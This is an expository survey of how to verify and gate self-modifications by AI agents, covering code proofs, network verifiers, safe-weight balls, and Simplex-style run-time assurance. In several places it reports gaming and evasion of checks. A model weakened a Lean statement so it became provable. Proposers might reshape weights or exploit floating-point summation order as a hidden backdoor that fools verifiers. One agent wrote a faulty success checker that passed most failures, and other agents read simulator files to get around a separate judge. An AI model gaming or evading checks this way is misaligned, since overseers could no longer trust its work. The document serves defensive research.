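EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 specified ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 MB, on a modelled RISC-V processor and Linux system. They establish that the programs exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. seL4's proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification says, so the effort behind the two results isn't directly comparable. But it would often be useful for a gate to require that code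 never crashes or corrupts memory, and proving this no longer takes years of expert work.

These proofs concern machine code, so they don't require describing a high-level language or trusting a compiler. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two companies used leading AI models, under expert guidance, to produce a proof about a complete x86 program, including the program's copy of the standard C library. Most PCs and servers use x86 processors.

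Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model invents a nonsensical proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. This is right as long as the checker is correct, and BCF's checker was not. The proof must also be of the right statement. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove, and that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement.

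In one example, a model had to translate the false claim "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45) into the proof language Lean. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption was impossible and the false claim became provable.

The gate should therefore supply the statement and accept only the code and the proof from the proposer. Eisenach and colleagues make the same point about L3M's own source code. A change that breaks one of its theorems won't compile, but a change that rewrites the theorem may still compile, so someone other than the agent has to control the theorems. If a model does draft a specification, automatic checks can catch some of the worst flaws. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) mentions checks for missing or trivially true claims about a program's result and for commands that bypass the proof. A person still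 has to decide whether the remaining claims are the ones that matter.

### Agent-written tools in L3M

L3M already accepts some code that its agents write. An agent that keeps repeating the same steps, such as searching every file for unfinished work, can write a small Lean program to do them. If the program passes L3M's checks, it becomes available as a new tool the next time the agent starts.

Here the certificate is the program's type. In ordinary languages, a type specifies what kind of data a function takes and returns. In L3M it also specifies what the program may do, such as read files or use the network. A program that fetches a web page fails the type check unless its type declares network access. Lean uses the same mechanism to check mathematical proofs, so L3M doesn't need a separate checker. L3M also rejects unsafe operations and unproven assumptions, and it gives the program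 only permissions that the agent already has.

Eisenach and colleagues prove that several of the individual checks work, but they support the claim that the checks together confine every malicious program only with an informal argument and tests.

They also measured how the restrictions affected performance, using Claude Opus 5 on 37 tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, with three attempts at each. The agent solved 41.7 per cent of the tasks when it had an unreviewed shell and 27.0 per cent when it had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or limit in advance. When it could not write its own tools, it solved 24.3 per cent, a difference of one task. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, solved 59.5 per cent with its permission checks turned off. Part of that gap is probably due to tuning, since L3M was an unoptimised first version.

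So the restricted agent solved about two thirds as many tasks as the one with a shell. The sample is small, but the loss is substantial, and many developers would probably not accept it for everyday work. It would be easier to accept for changes an agent makes to its own scaffold, which are less frequent and have more lasting effects.

### Prompts

This approach doesn't work for prompts. Suppose the agent proposes to replace "Ask the user before deleting files" with "Delete files that are no longer needed". The scaffold's code stays the same, but the model may act differently. An analyser that examines only the prompt and the scaffold can't predict how the model will act, because that depends on the model's weights.

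Sound static analysis can still prove what the scaffold will allow after an edit to the prompt. An analysis of the tool-calling code that treats the model's output as any string already covers every possible prompt. If it proves that the deletion tool works only on files under /work/, that remains true after the edit.

The old prompt did not guarantee that the agent would ask before deleting. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* notes that safety rules written in plain text are not enforced unless code blocks the forbidden tool calls. If the designer wants a guarantee, the deletion tool itself should ask the user for confirmation, so that no prompt edit can remove that step.

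A code patch can also edit prompts. A scaffold sends tool descriptions, and often error messages, to the model, so changing one of these strings may change the model's behaviour. A proof about the code remains valid, but a reviewer who reads only the checker's result could miss the effect on the model.

The gate should also treat a change to permissions differently from a change to a prompt, even if both are one-line edits. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends human approval for any change that affects permissions, network access, credentials, or the requirement for human review. L3M applies a similar rule to prompts for roles that several agents share. An agent can draft a new prompt, but only a human can publish it.

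Permissions limit the damage a bad prompt can do but don't eliminate it. An agent that may write only under /work/ can still fill every report there with errors.

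## Restricting changes to neural network weights

A proposer can also change an AI system by changing its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. One update may alter millions of them, and nobody can tell what it does by reading the new values. A checker can still treat the network as a simple program. In a feed-forward network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The function is often ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network has no loops, so the checker needs no widening, and every run takes the same number of steps. A checker for ReLU networks can therefore be both sound and complete, but it may take far too long.

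### Why exact answers are expensive

Each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs 0. If a checker fixes one of these two cases for every neuron, the network becomes a linear function, and standard algorithms can quickly find its largest output. But 300 neurons have up to 2^300 combinations of cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies these case splits as the cause of the exponential growth in the search.

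*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verification is hard because a network can encode a puzzle with true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "a or not b or c". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true. The condition above becomes the neuron ReLU(b − a − c). If all the inputs are 0 or 1, it outputs 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. To exclude values in between, the network also includes the term x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. The sum of all these terms can reach 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A checker that can always decide whether the sum stays positive can therefore solve any such puzzle, and nobody knows a fast method for that.

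This describes the worst case. Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to, which let it handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Its case study was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype has 45 networks of 300 neurons each. In that study, some properties took days to check, and some runs never finished. The annual competition for these tools now allows 116 seconds per property. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within that limit.

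### A network with two neurons

Most of this progress comes from better over-approximations. Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5. It is true because y is the distance between x1 and x2, which is never more than 1.

Interval analysis puts each difference in [−1, 1], so each ReLU is in [0, 1] and y is in [0, 2]. The checker raises a false alarm because the intervals don't record that one difference is the negative of the other, which means only one of the two neurons can be active at a time.

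A linear bound keeps this information. For any z between −1 and 1,

ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2,

because the right-hand side is the straight line from 0 at z = −1 to 1 at z = 1, and ReLU never rises above that line. Applying the bound to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, so the checker accepts the network. It could also have split the problem into the cases x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≤ x2. In each case one neuron outputs 0 and the other at most 1. Current tools split cases only when linear bounds, which take less computation, are not enough.

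Now suppose the proposer wants to raise the second neuron's output weight from 1 to 1.2. The new output is

y′ = ReLU(x1 − x2) + 1.2 × ReLU(x2 − x1) = y + 0.2 × ReLU(x2 − x1).

The extra term is at most 0.2, and the old proof shows that y is at most 1, so y′ is at most 1.2. The gate can accept the update without analysing the network again. If the proposer suggests a weight of 1.8, the same reasoning gives a bound of 1.8 and the gate rejects the update. This rejection is correct because x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 give an output of exactly 1.8.

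Reusing the old proof can also cause false alarms. If the proposer raises both output weights to 1.4, each change adds at most 0.4, so the bound is again 1.8. But every output is exactly 1.4 times the old one, so none exceeds 1.4. A new analysis with the linear bounds would show this, so a gate could try the faster test first and run the full analysis only if that test fails.

### What current verifiers can prove

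Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds like the one above, tunes them on a graphics processor, and splits cases when the bounds are too loose. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Most of the problems concern either robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer, or limits on a controller's output. Here are five of the benchmarks:

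| Benchmark | Weights and other parameters | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Turning advice obeys set rules over ranges of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
| Collins RUL | 60,000 to 262,000 | The predicted life of an aircraft part responds sensibly to sensor changes | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 |
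| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label stays the same under small changes to the image | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | The label stays the same under changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16, the largest network in the table, was easier to verify than the smallest transformers. The number of parameters matters less than how many neurons can switch between cases within the input region, and changing a few pixels probably leaves most of VGG-16's neurons in the same case. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are also harder to bound because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. The competition's transformers are unusually shallow and narrow, and they label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

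These solve rates don't predict how a gate would perform on real updates. The transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks exclude problems that a simple method could already solve, which lowers the rates. But they also use regions small enough for proofs to be plausible, which raises them.

The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on how it is written. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify, because more of its neurons can switch between active and inactive. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems that used either the rewritten networks or the originals, while the third-placed tool, PyRAT, solved 94. As with code, a proposer whose correct update fails verification could look for an equivalent form that passes.

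Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer, or claimed a counterexample without a valid one to show. The winner had one such answer and another tool, NeuralSAT, had 94. An invalid counterexample would only make a gate reject a good update, but an invalid proof could make it accept a bad one. Invalid proofs can go undetected in the competition because the scoring rules treat a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner, but the benchmark's designers had removed the problems for which they could find a counterexample. ACT may have a better method for transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. It gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

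Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require a proof that a separate program can check, which is how the eBPF certificates work. Such proofs matter more now that AI systems write verifiers. The developers of Vibecheck, the runner-up, used Claude Code to build it in two months, and it solved 3,108 problems with no incorrect answers.

### Training networks for verification

If a checker can't handle a code patch, the gate can return it to the proposer to be rewritten. The equivalent for weights is certified training. For each training example, a bound-propagation method computes a bound on the worst output the network could give anywhere in a small region around the example, and training adjusts the weights to improve that bound. The same kind of bound then works well on the trained network.

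This usually costs accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the two standard measures. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that the network labels correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the answer is right throughout the surrounding region. Ladner and colleagues list both for six networks that represent the state of the art. These three have the same basic design:

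| Images | Largest change per pixel | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Networks trained only for accuracy label more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so even the weakest of these guarantees lowers accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Certified training also doesn't always make verification fast. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties it checked across the six networks. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but its certified accuracy fell to 60.3 per cent and verification timed out on one property in seven.

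The loss of accuracy is much smaller on easy tasks. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier with a machine-checked proof. On handwritten digits, a suitably trained network was correct and certifiably robust on about 95.4 per cent of test images, 0.3 points below the best result from certifiers without such a proof. On CIFAR-10, a network of the same simple type reached only 57.7 per cent accuracy.

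Better training methods have reduced the loss of accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) trains a certifiable network to imitate the internal features of one that resists attacks in practice but is hard to verify. This improved the trade-off on standard image benchmarks, but the paper still describes the standard performance of the best certifiable networks as "far from ideal". A designer could reasonably accept that for a small controller, but losing this much accuracy would defeat the purpose of updating a general-purpose model, whose owner wants updates mainly to make it more capable.

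### Comparing the old network with the new one

Proving a property of the new network from scratch may be unnecessary if the old one already has it. The gate can instead try to prove that the two networks nearly agree:

|new(x) − old(x)| ≤ ε for all x in R,

where R is a region of inputs and ε is a small tolerance. If the old network's output stays at least ε inside its limit throughout R, the new network's output stays within the limit too.

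Analysing the two networks separately rarely proves this. In the two-neuron example with a new weight of 1.2, interval analysis bounds the old output by [0, 2] and the new one by [0, 2.2], which shows only that the difference is between −2 and 2.2. If the checker instead tracks the difference from neuron to neuron, it finds no difference at either hidden neuron and at most 0.2 at the output.

Difference verification uses this idea. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) traces it to ReluDiff, a tool that bounds the differences with symbolic intervals, whose endpoints can be formulas in the inputs. *NeuroDiff* (2020) improves on ReluDiff with finer approximations. It first computes the range of every neuron in both networks and the difference between each matching pair, then uses both to bound the difference at the output. The original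 purpose was to check that a compressed network still behaves like the full one, but the method suits any update that doesn't change the network's structure.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) found that reasoning about the differences between networks helps verify some equivalence properties but not others. The paper proposes a property that takes the network's confidence into account, which lets a proof cover large parts of the input space instead of small regions around chosen examples. This would be useful for a gate that screens updates, because an update that is harmless near the test examples may do something unexpected elsewhere. The latest version of the competition's specification language can describe several networks in one property, which gives developers of general verifiers a standard way to state equivalence problems.

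A gate can also verify a whole range of weights before anyone proposes an update. In the two-neuron example, suppose both output weights are between 0 and 1.5. The output is then at most 1.5 times the original y, and so at most 1.5. This proof covers every such pair of weights, including the pair of 1.4s that the quick test rejected. The gate then only has to check that the proposed weights are in range, as it would for a table of parameters.

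*Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023) computes output bounds for such sets of networks. *NNV3* (2026) does something similar with a tool called ModelStar, which allows for uncertainty in both the inputs and the weights. ModelStar is mainly meant to cover small errors from hardware faults or from storing weights with fewer digits. It handles fully connected layers and the convolutional layers common in image networks. Neither method was designed to approve training updates, which may change every layer at once. Each layer can amplify changes from earlier layers, so the permitted ranges may have to be very narrow in a deep network.

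### Rounding in deployed networks

All the proofs so far treat weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers round them. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that many verifiers could reach false conclusions because they mishandled rounding. They searched efficiently for inputs that contradicted one verifier's robustness proofs, and built networks that made another verifier give wrong results.

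A verifier that rounds its own calculations safely can still prove a property of a network that computes different results from the deployed one. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. Rearranged as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, it gives 1. Graphics processors divide long sums among many units, so the order can vary between machines and between runs.

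An attacker can use this as a hidden switch by making some of a network's weights compute such a sum and others produce harmful outputs only if the result is 0. In exact arithmetic the result is always 1, so a verifier can correctly prove that the ideal network is safe, even though the deployed network produces harmful outputs on any machine that adds in an order that gives 0. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic in this way, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. This is a serious problem for a gate, because the proposer chooses the weights and may know what hardware will run them.

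The problem is easier for Astrée because C code specifies the order of its operations. A gate for weights could require the deployed software to use a fixed order and then analyse that order. Szász and colleagues mention another option, fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error. A cruder option is to add the largest error that any order could produce at the permitted precision. The hidden switch relies on enormous numbers that nearly cancel, so its error bound would also be enormous and the gate would reject the network. This method would be sound, but it might also reject many harmless networks with long sums.

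The competition doesn't settle such cases. It runs each counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If the output misses a violation by 0.0001 or less, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but so does a tool that reported a proof that no violation exists.

### A ball of safe weights

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, applies the idea of a verified range of weights directly to self-modification. Start with weights θ₀ that someone has already verified, and let the margin m be the distance between the system's behaviour and the nearest violation. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast behaviour can change with the weights. Moving the weights by a distance d changes the behaviour by at most L × d. The gate accepts new weights θ if

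‖θ − θ₀‖ < m / L,

where the left-hand side is the distance between the new and old weights. The change in behaviour is then less than L × (m / L) = m, which is too small to cause a violation. The accepted weights form a ball around θ₀.

In the two-neuron network, for example, the output is at most 1 and the limit is 1.5, so the margin is 0.5. Changing the second output weight by some amount changes the output by no more than that amount, so L is 1 and the radius is 0.5. The ball includes a weight of 1.2 but not 1.8.

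Scrivens contrasts the ball with gates that classify updates as safe or unsafe from their features. Suppose such a gate scores each update, and the scores of safe and unsafe updates follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. If the chances of accepting an unsafe update may total at most 1 over a million proposals, each chance must be about one in a million. A threshold that strict accepts only about 87 of a million safe updates, whereas Scrivens estimates that the ball accepts about 500,000.

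The calculation for the classifier is correct under its assumptions. The figure for the ball is half of a million, which assumes the ball accepts half of all safe updates at every step. Both figures also count every safe update as useful, whether or not it improves the system.

#### The GPT-2 experiment

Scrivens tested the ball on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and allowed changes only to 147,456 parameters in small added matrices called adapters. An update counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. All 50 sampled updates inside the ball were safe, and Scrivens reports that the gate accepted 35.2 per cent of safe updates.

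That percentage depends on how the experiment sampled updates. It drew 50 updates from inside the ball and 100 from outside, and 92 of the outside updates were also safe. The gate therefore accepted 50 of 142 safe updates, or 35.2 per cent. Drawing 200 from outside would have lowered the rate without any change to the gate or the model.

The radius didn't come from the formula either. The margin was 16.31 and the estimated L was 0.168, so the formula, m / L, gives a radius of about 97. Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the length of the adapter's parameter vector. Inside this much smaller ball, perplexity rose by at most about 0.05, which is far from the safety limit. The result shows that small random changes to an adapter barely affect perplexity, but it doesn't test the bound.

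The estimate of L is a bigger problem. Scrivens measured how fast perplexity changed in 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five. This would underestimate L if perplexity rose steeply in just one direction. In a space with 147,456 dimensions, a random direction typically has only 1/384 of its length along the steep one. Even the largest of 100 measurements would probably show less than 1 per cent of the true slope, so multiplying by five would still leave the estimate at least 20 times too low. A proposer doesn't have to choose directions at random, and training selects directions that change behaviour.

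Scrivens acknowledges that the guarantee depends on the estimate and describes the gap between the estimated and provable constants as an engineering problem. The companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), reports both constants for a controller with 17,408 parameters. The estimated constant was 8.5, which gave a radius of 0.0238, while the provable constant was 6,533, which gave a radius of 0.00003. The true constant may be far below the provable one, but a sound gate must use the provable one until a tighter bound is proved.

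For GPT-2, Scrivens also derives a formula for a provable constant and lists a radius of 0.00018 per layer, enough for about three and a half training steps. Even this radius may be too large. In the derivation, a change in one layer can grow as it passes through later layers, but the radius listed for each of the four models is close to 0.3 divided by the product of the number of layers and the constant for one layer, which seems to leave out that growth.

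#### Moving the ball

A useful series of updates will soon reach the edge of the ball. The companion paper therefore moves the centre to the best weights found so far and starts again. The old proof doesn't cover the new ball, so the procedure has to check the new centre and find its margin and constant. The expensive verification still happens, only less often. (The gate should measure distance from the verified centre, not from the last accepted update, or small steps could add up to a large one.)

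Scrivens moved the centre of the ball 42 times while training Qwen2.5-7B, a 7.6-billion-parameter model, and detected no safety violations in 200 steps. The Lipschitz constants were again estimates, and "safe" meant passing a set of test prompts. A stricter 50-prompt test, which replaced the original, detected 20 violations that the original had missed. How far the ball can be trusted therefore depends on the test used to approve the weights at its centre.

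#### Is the ball different from a classifier?

Scrivens concludes that gates should use verification instead of classification. But the ball test is also a rule that accepts or rejects each update. According to one of the paper's results, a classifier with no false acceptances can't accept any safe updates, yet according to another, the ball test accepts safe updates with no false acceptances. Both results can be true only if the classifier has less information than the ball test uses. The first result assumes that any set of updates containing some safe ones also contains some unsafe ones. That assumption is false if the gate has access to the weights and to a ball known to contain only safe ones. A classifier that used the distance from θ₀ as its only feature could apply the same rule as the ball test.

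So the advantage comes from knowing a safe region, and verification is one way to identify it. This is a good reason to verify, but it doesn't establish a limit that applies to every gate that uses a classifier.

A related weakness is that the experiments don't show whether the ball can separate safe changes from unsafe ones. In the companion paper, classifiers judged random changes to a controller with 240 parameters, and about 19 per cent of the changes were safe. A typical change had a length of about 0.155, while the ball's radius was 0.0073, so the ball would have rejected practically all of them. It accepted 500 out of 500 only when the changes were about 30 times smaller, and all 500 were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have scored just as well.

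The ball test is still sound if someone proves the margin and the constant, and it takes almost no compute to run. It looks practical for small controllers and very small updates. For language models, nobody has yet proved a constant that allows much useful training.

### Small regions and language models

Even with enough computing power to apply all these methods to a large language model, a gate would still need a property worth proving. Nearly all robustness proofs concern a small region around one input. That works for images because changing every pixel of an image slightly doesn't change what it shows, so the right answer is the same throughout the region.

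Text has no comparable notion of a small change. "Delete the old files" and "Don't delete the old files" differ by one word but call for opposite actions, and two requests with the same meaning may have no words in common. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, and a checker can draw a small region around those numbers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for GPT-2 and checks whether the model's prediction of the next token stays the same. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. The certificates depend on a safety multiplier chosen by experiment, so they aren't proofs either. A region that small probably contains no other real text, so the result covers numerical noise but not reworded requests.

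The competition's safeNLP benchmark tries to test whether a classifier gives reworded sentences the same label. Its designers took questions such as whether a chatbot is human, generated variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around each group of variations. A verifier must prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label, or find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But many points in a box may correspond to no sentence, so some counterexamples may be harmless. A wording that nobody generated may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers.

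The outputs are as much of a problem as the inputs. Whether an answer is honest or harmful depends on its meaning across hundreds of tokens, which a bound on the next token's score doesn't capture.

Requiring the new model to agree with the old one would suit an update meant only to make the model smaller or faster. But most updates are meant to change the model's outputs, so a gate that required agreement would reject them.

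## Limiting what an unverified change can do

A designer can let an agent change weights and prompts that no checker can analyse, as long as something outside them limits the harm they can do. The proof then covers the boundary, which is the code and hardware through which the weights and prompts affect everything else. To accept a modification, the gate only has to confirm that it does not change the boundary.

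### Aviation's rules for changeable software

Airlines can change some of the software on their aircraft, such as parameter settings and databases, without having each change certified. DO-178C, the main standard for certifying aircraft software, calls this user-modifiable software. The FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003), the US aviation regulator's guidance on the previous version of the standard, requires that no change or failure in the modifiable part can disable the protection around it. The protection can't depend on anything the user does, and it must withstand deliberate attempts to breach it. Any software that provides the protection must meet the highest assurance level of the whole system. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which also covers DO-178C, requires the modifiable part to meet whatever level its own possible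 failures call for.

Partitioning, one form of protection, separates programs that share a computer so that a fault in one cannot corrupt another's memory or use up its processor time. The FAA gives the example of a navigation system that runs on an existing operating system. Losing navigation would be a minor failure, but showing the crew a wrong position would usually be a major one. If partitioning ensures that the operating system can cause only a loss of navigation, the operating system needs only the evidence required for minor failures. Partitioning can therefore reduce how much has to be proved about a component by limiting the failures it can cause.

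ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) describes how to limit the behavior of functions that developers cannot certify in the usual way. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones. A safety monitor watches the aircraft, and a switch hands control to a recovery function if the uncertified function is about to cause a hazard. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet the assurance level set by a safety assessment. According to ASTM, one benefit is that developers can upgrade the uncertified function after certification with few changes to the approval. This is probably aviation's closest equivalent to a gate for self-modifications, and one of the standard's examples is a neural network that adapts a drone's flight control.

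Rules for machine learning were still unfinished in late 2026. EASA's November 2025 proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, for later (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* appeared. EASA's draft guidance from June does address reinforcement learning. ED-324, a joint standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE, has been delayed. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a report on reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027.

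None of this is a settled way to approve a system that keeps learning in service. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) asks for monitoring after deployment and for configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use. Those requirements suit a fixed model that people replace with approved versions. EASA does not explain in the paper how they would apply to a model that changes during a flight.

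### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described the design behind run-time assurance in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The design became known as the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. An unverified controller normally runs the system. A simpler, verified baseline controller stands by, and a verified switch hands control to the baseline while the baseline can still prevent harm.

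For example, a vehicle might be travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall. It can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², its brakes slow it at 5 m/s², and the baseline controller only brakes. Every 0.1 seconds, the switch measures speed and distance and selects the controller for the next 0.1 seconds.

The switch has to allow for the worst command the unverified controller could give, which is full acceleration for the whole period:

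1. The vehicle travels 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2 + 0.01 metres.
2. Its speed rises to 20.2 m/s.
3. Stopping from that speed takes 20.2² / (2 × 5) = 40.804 metres.

The unverified controller may therefore keep control for another period only if the wall is at least 42.814 metres away, or about 42.8. For a speed v, a period T, a maximum acceleration a and a braking rate b, the rule is

distance ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / (2b).

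The proof uses the invariant that the vehicle can stop before the wall. If the test passes, this remains true for the next period, whatever the controller does. If the test fails, the baseline applies the brakes, and the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. So if the invariant is true at the start, it stays true.

Suppose the wall is only 41 metres away. The test fails, so the baseline brakes. The vehicle could stop with 1 metre to spare, and this margin stays the same as the vehicle slows. At lower speeds the unverified controller can do less damage in 0.1 seconds, so the test requires a smaller margin. After 2.6 seconds, at 7 m/s and 5.9 metres from the wall, the test passes again and the unverified controller can regain control.

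The argument doesn't depend on how the unverified controller works, so the controller could be a neural network in the middle of retraining or code that an agent rewrote a second ago. But it must not be able to change the switch, the baseline or the sensor readings, or to delay the switch. If it used so much processor time that the switch missed one check, the vehicle could hit the wall at about 5 m/s.

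The rule is also cautious because it does not depend on the command the controller proposes. At 41 metres, a command to brake at 3 m/s² would be safe, since the vehicle would need only 40.794 metres in total. A switch that checks each command could allow this one, provided the vehicle then carries out exactly that command.

The guarantee covers only collisions, so a useless controller could still leave the vehicle parked in front of the wall forever.

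### Controllers that learn behind a switch

In the original Simplex design, the unverified controller stays off once the baseline has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses a neural network as the unverified controller and retrains it while the baseline is in control. At each step, the system simulates the command the network would have given and penalises the network if the baseline could not have recovered from it. The system returns control to the network once the vehicle is well clear of the point where the baseline would take over again.

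They tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. In 10,000 runs, the baseline took over at some point in 456, for a total of 70,974 steps, and the system updated the network at every one of those steps. They then ran the network without the switch from 1,000 starting positions, ending any run in which it gave an unrecoverable command:

| Updates during operation | Unrecoverable command | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
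|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Retraining helped a lot, and it helped more than an extra 3 million steps of ordinary training did. But the final network gave an unrecoverable command in 8 runs, so the rover still needed the switch. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, which probably made the task easier to learn.

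Their other main test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. Too much insulin lowers blood sugar dangerously, and a dose can't be removed once delivered. The baseline controller can only turn the pump off, so the switch has to act before any dose that would push blood sugar too low even if the pump were then turned off. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with an undertrained network. The baseline had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

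Shielding is a related method from reinforcement learning. A shield blocks or replaces individual actions instead of temporarily handing control to another controller. In a version by Alshiekh and colleagues, a program derives the shield from a formal safety rule and a finite model of the surroundings. For example, a cleaning robot must never enter a stairwell, and a corridor slopes towards the stairwell so steeply that the robot can't turn back. The program marks the stairwell as unsafe, then marks every position from which no action is sure to avoid the marked ones, and repeats this until there is nothing new to mark. The corridor is marked too, so the shield stops the robot from entering it.

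A controller can come to depend on a shield that replaces its unsafe actions with safe ones. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum, using two learning algorithms. When they replaced every unrecoverable action with a safe one and trained on the replacement, the controllers attempted an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. When they penalised unrecoverable actions instead, the controllers attempted none. The tests ran without a shield, so they don't show that the first group would be unsafe behind one, but they do show that good behaviour behind a shield is no reason to remove it. A modification that weakens the boundary should get a strict review, even if the boundary has had no obvious failure to prevent for months.

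### What happened with self-improving robots

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots that revise their own controllers, tools or training. One study it covers, in which an agent repeatedly revised the scaffold of a robot agent, shows why a boundary isn't enough. The robot got worse within a few rounds when the researchers accepted every revision, but its success rate on simulated household tasks rose from 51 to 67 per cent when they accepted only revisions that beat the current version.

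Another case shows how a test of success can fail when an agent writes it for itself. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models practise robot tasks in simulation, in some runs without instructions or an outside judge. One agent wrote a program to check whether the robot had placed an object correctly. It calibrated the program on 16 attempts, only three of which were failures, and in those three nothing had moved. The calibration presumably gave little information about attempts that moved the object to the wrong place. The program then passed 699 later attempts, 91 per cent of them wrongly.

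A pass also made the robot stop, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping. The agent saved the program's verdict as a fact, and it carried over to every later session. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6 per cent, against 15.5 and 23.6 per cent for two runs with the same setup but without that program. The faulty program may not explain the whole gap, because other runs with identical setups differed by as much as 20.9 percentage points. The error rate of 91 per cent doesn't depend on that comparison.

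Wang and colleagues had a separate judge grade the final controllers, so the faulty program could not inflate the reported score. The separation was incomplete, because some agents worked out the shapes of objects by reading the simulator's files.

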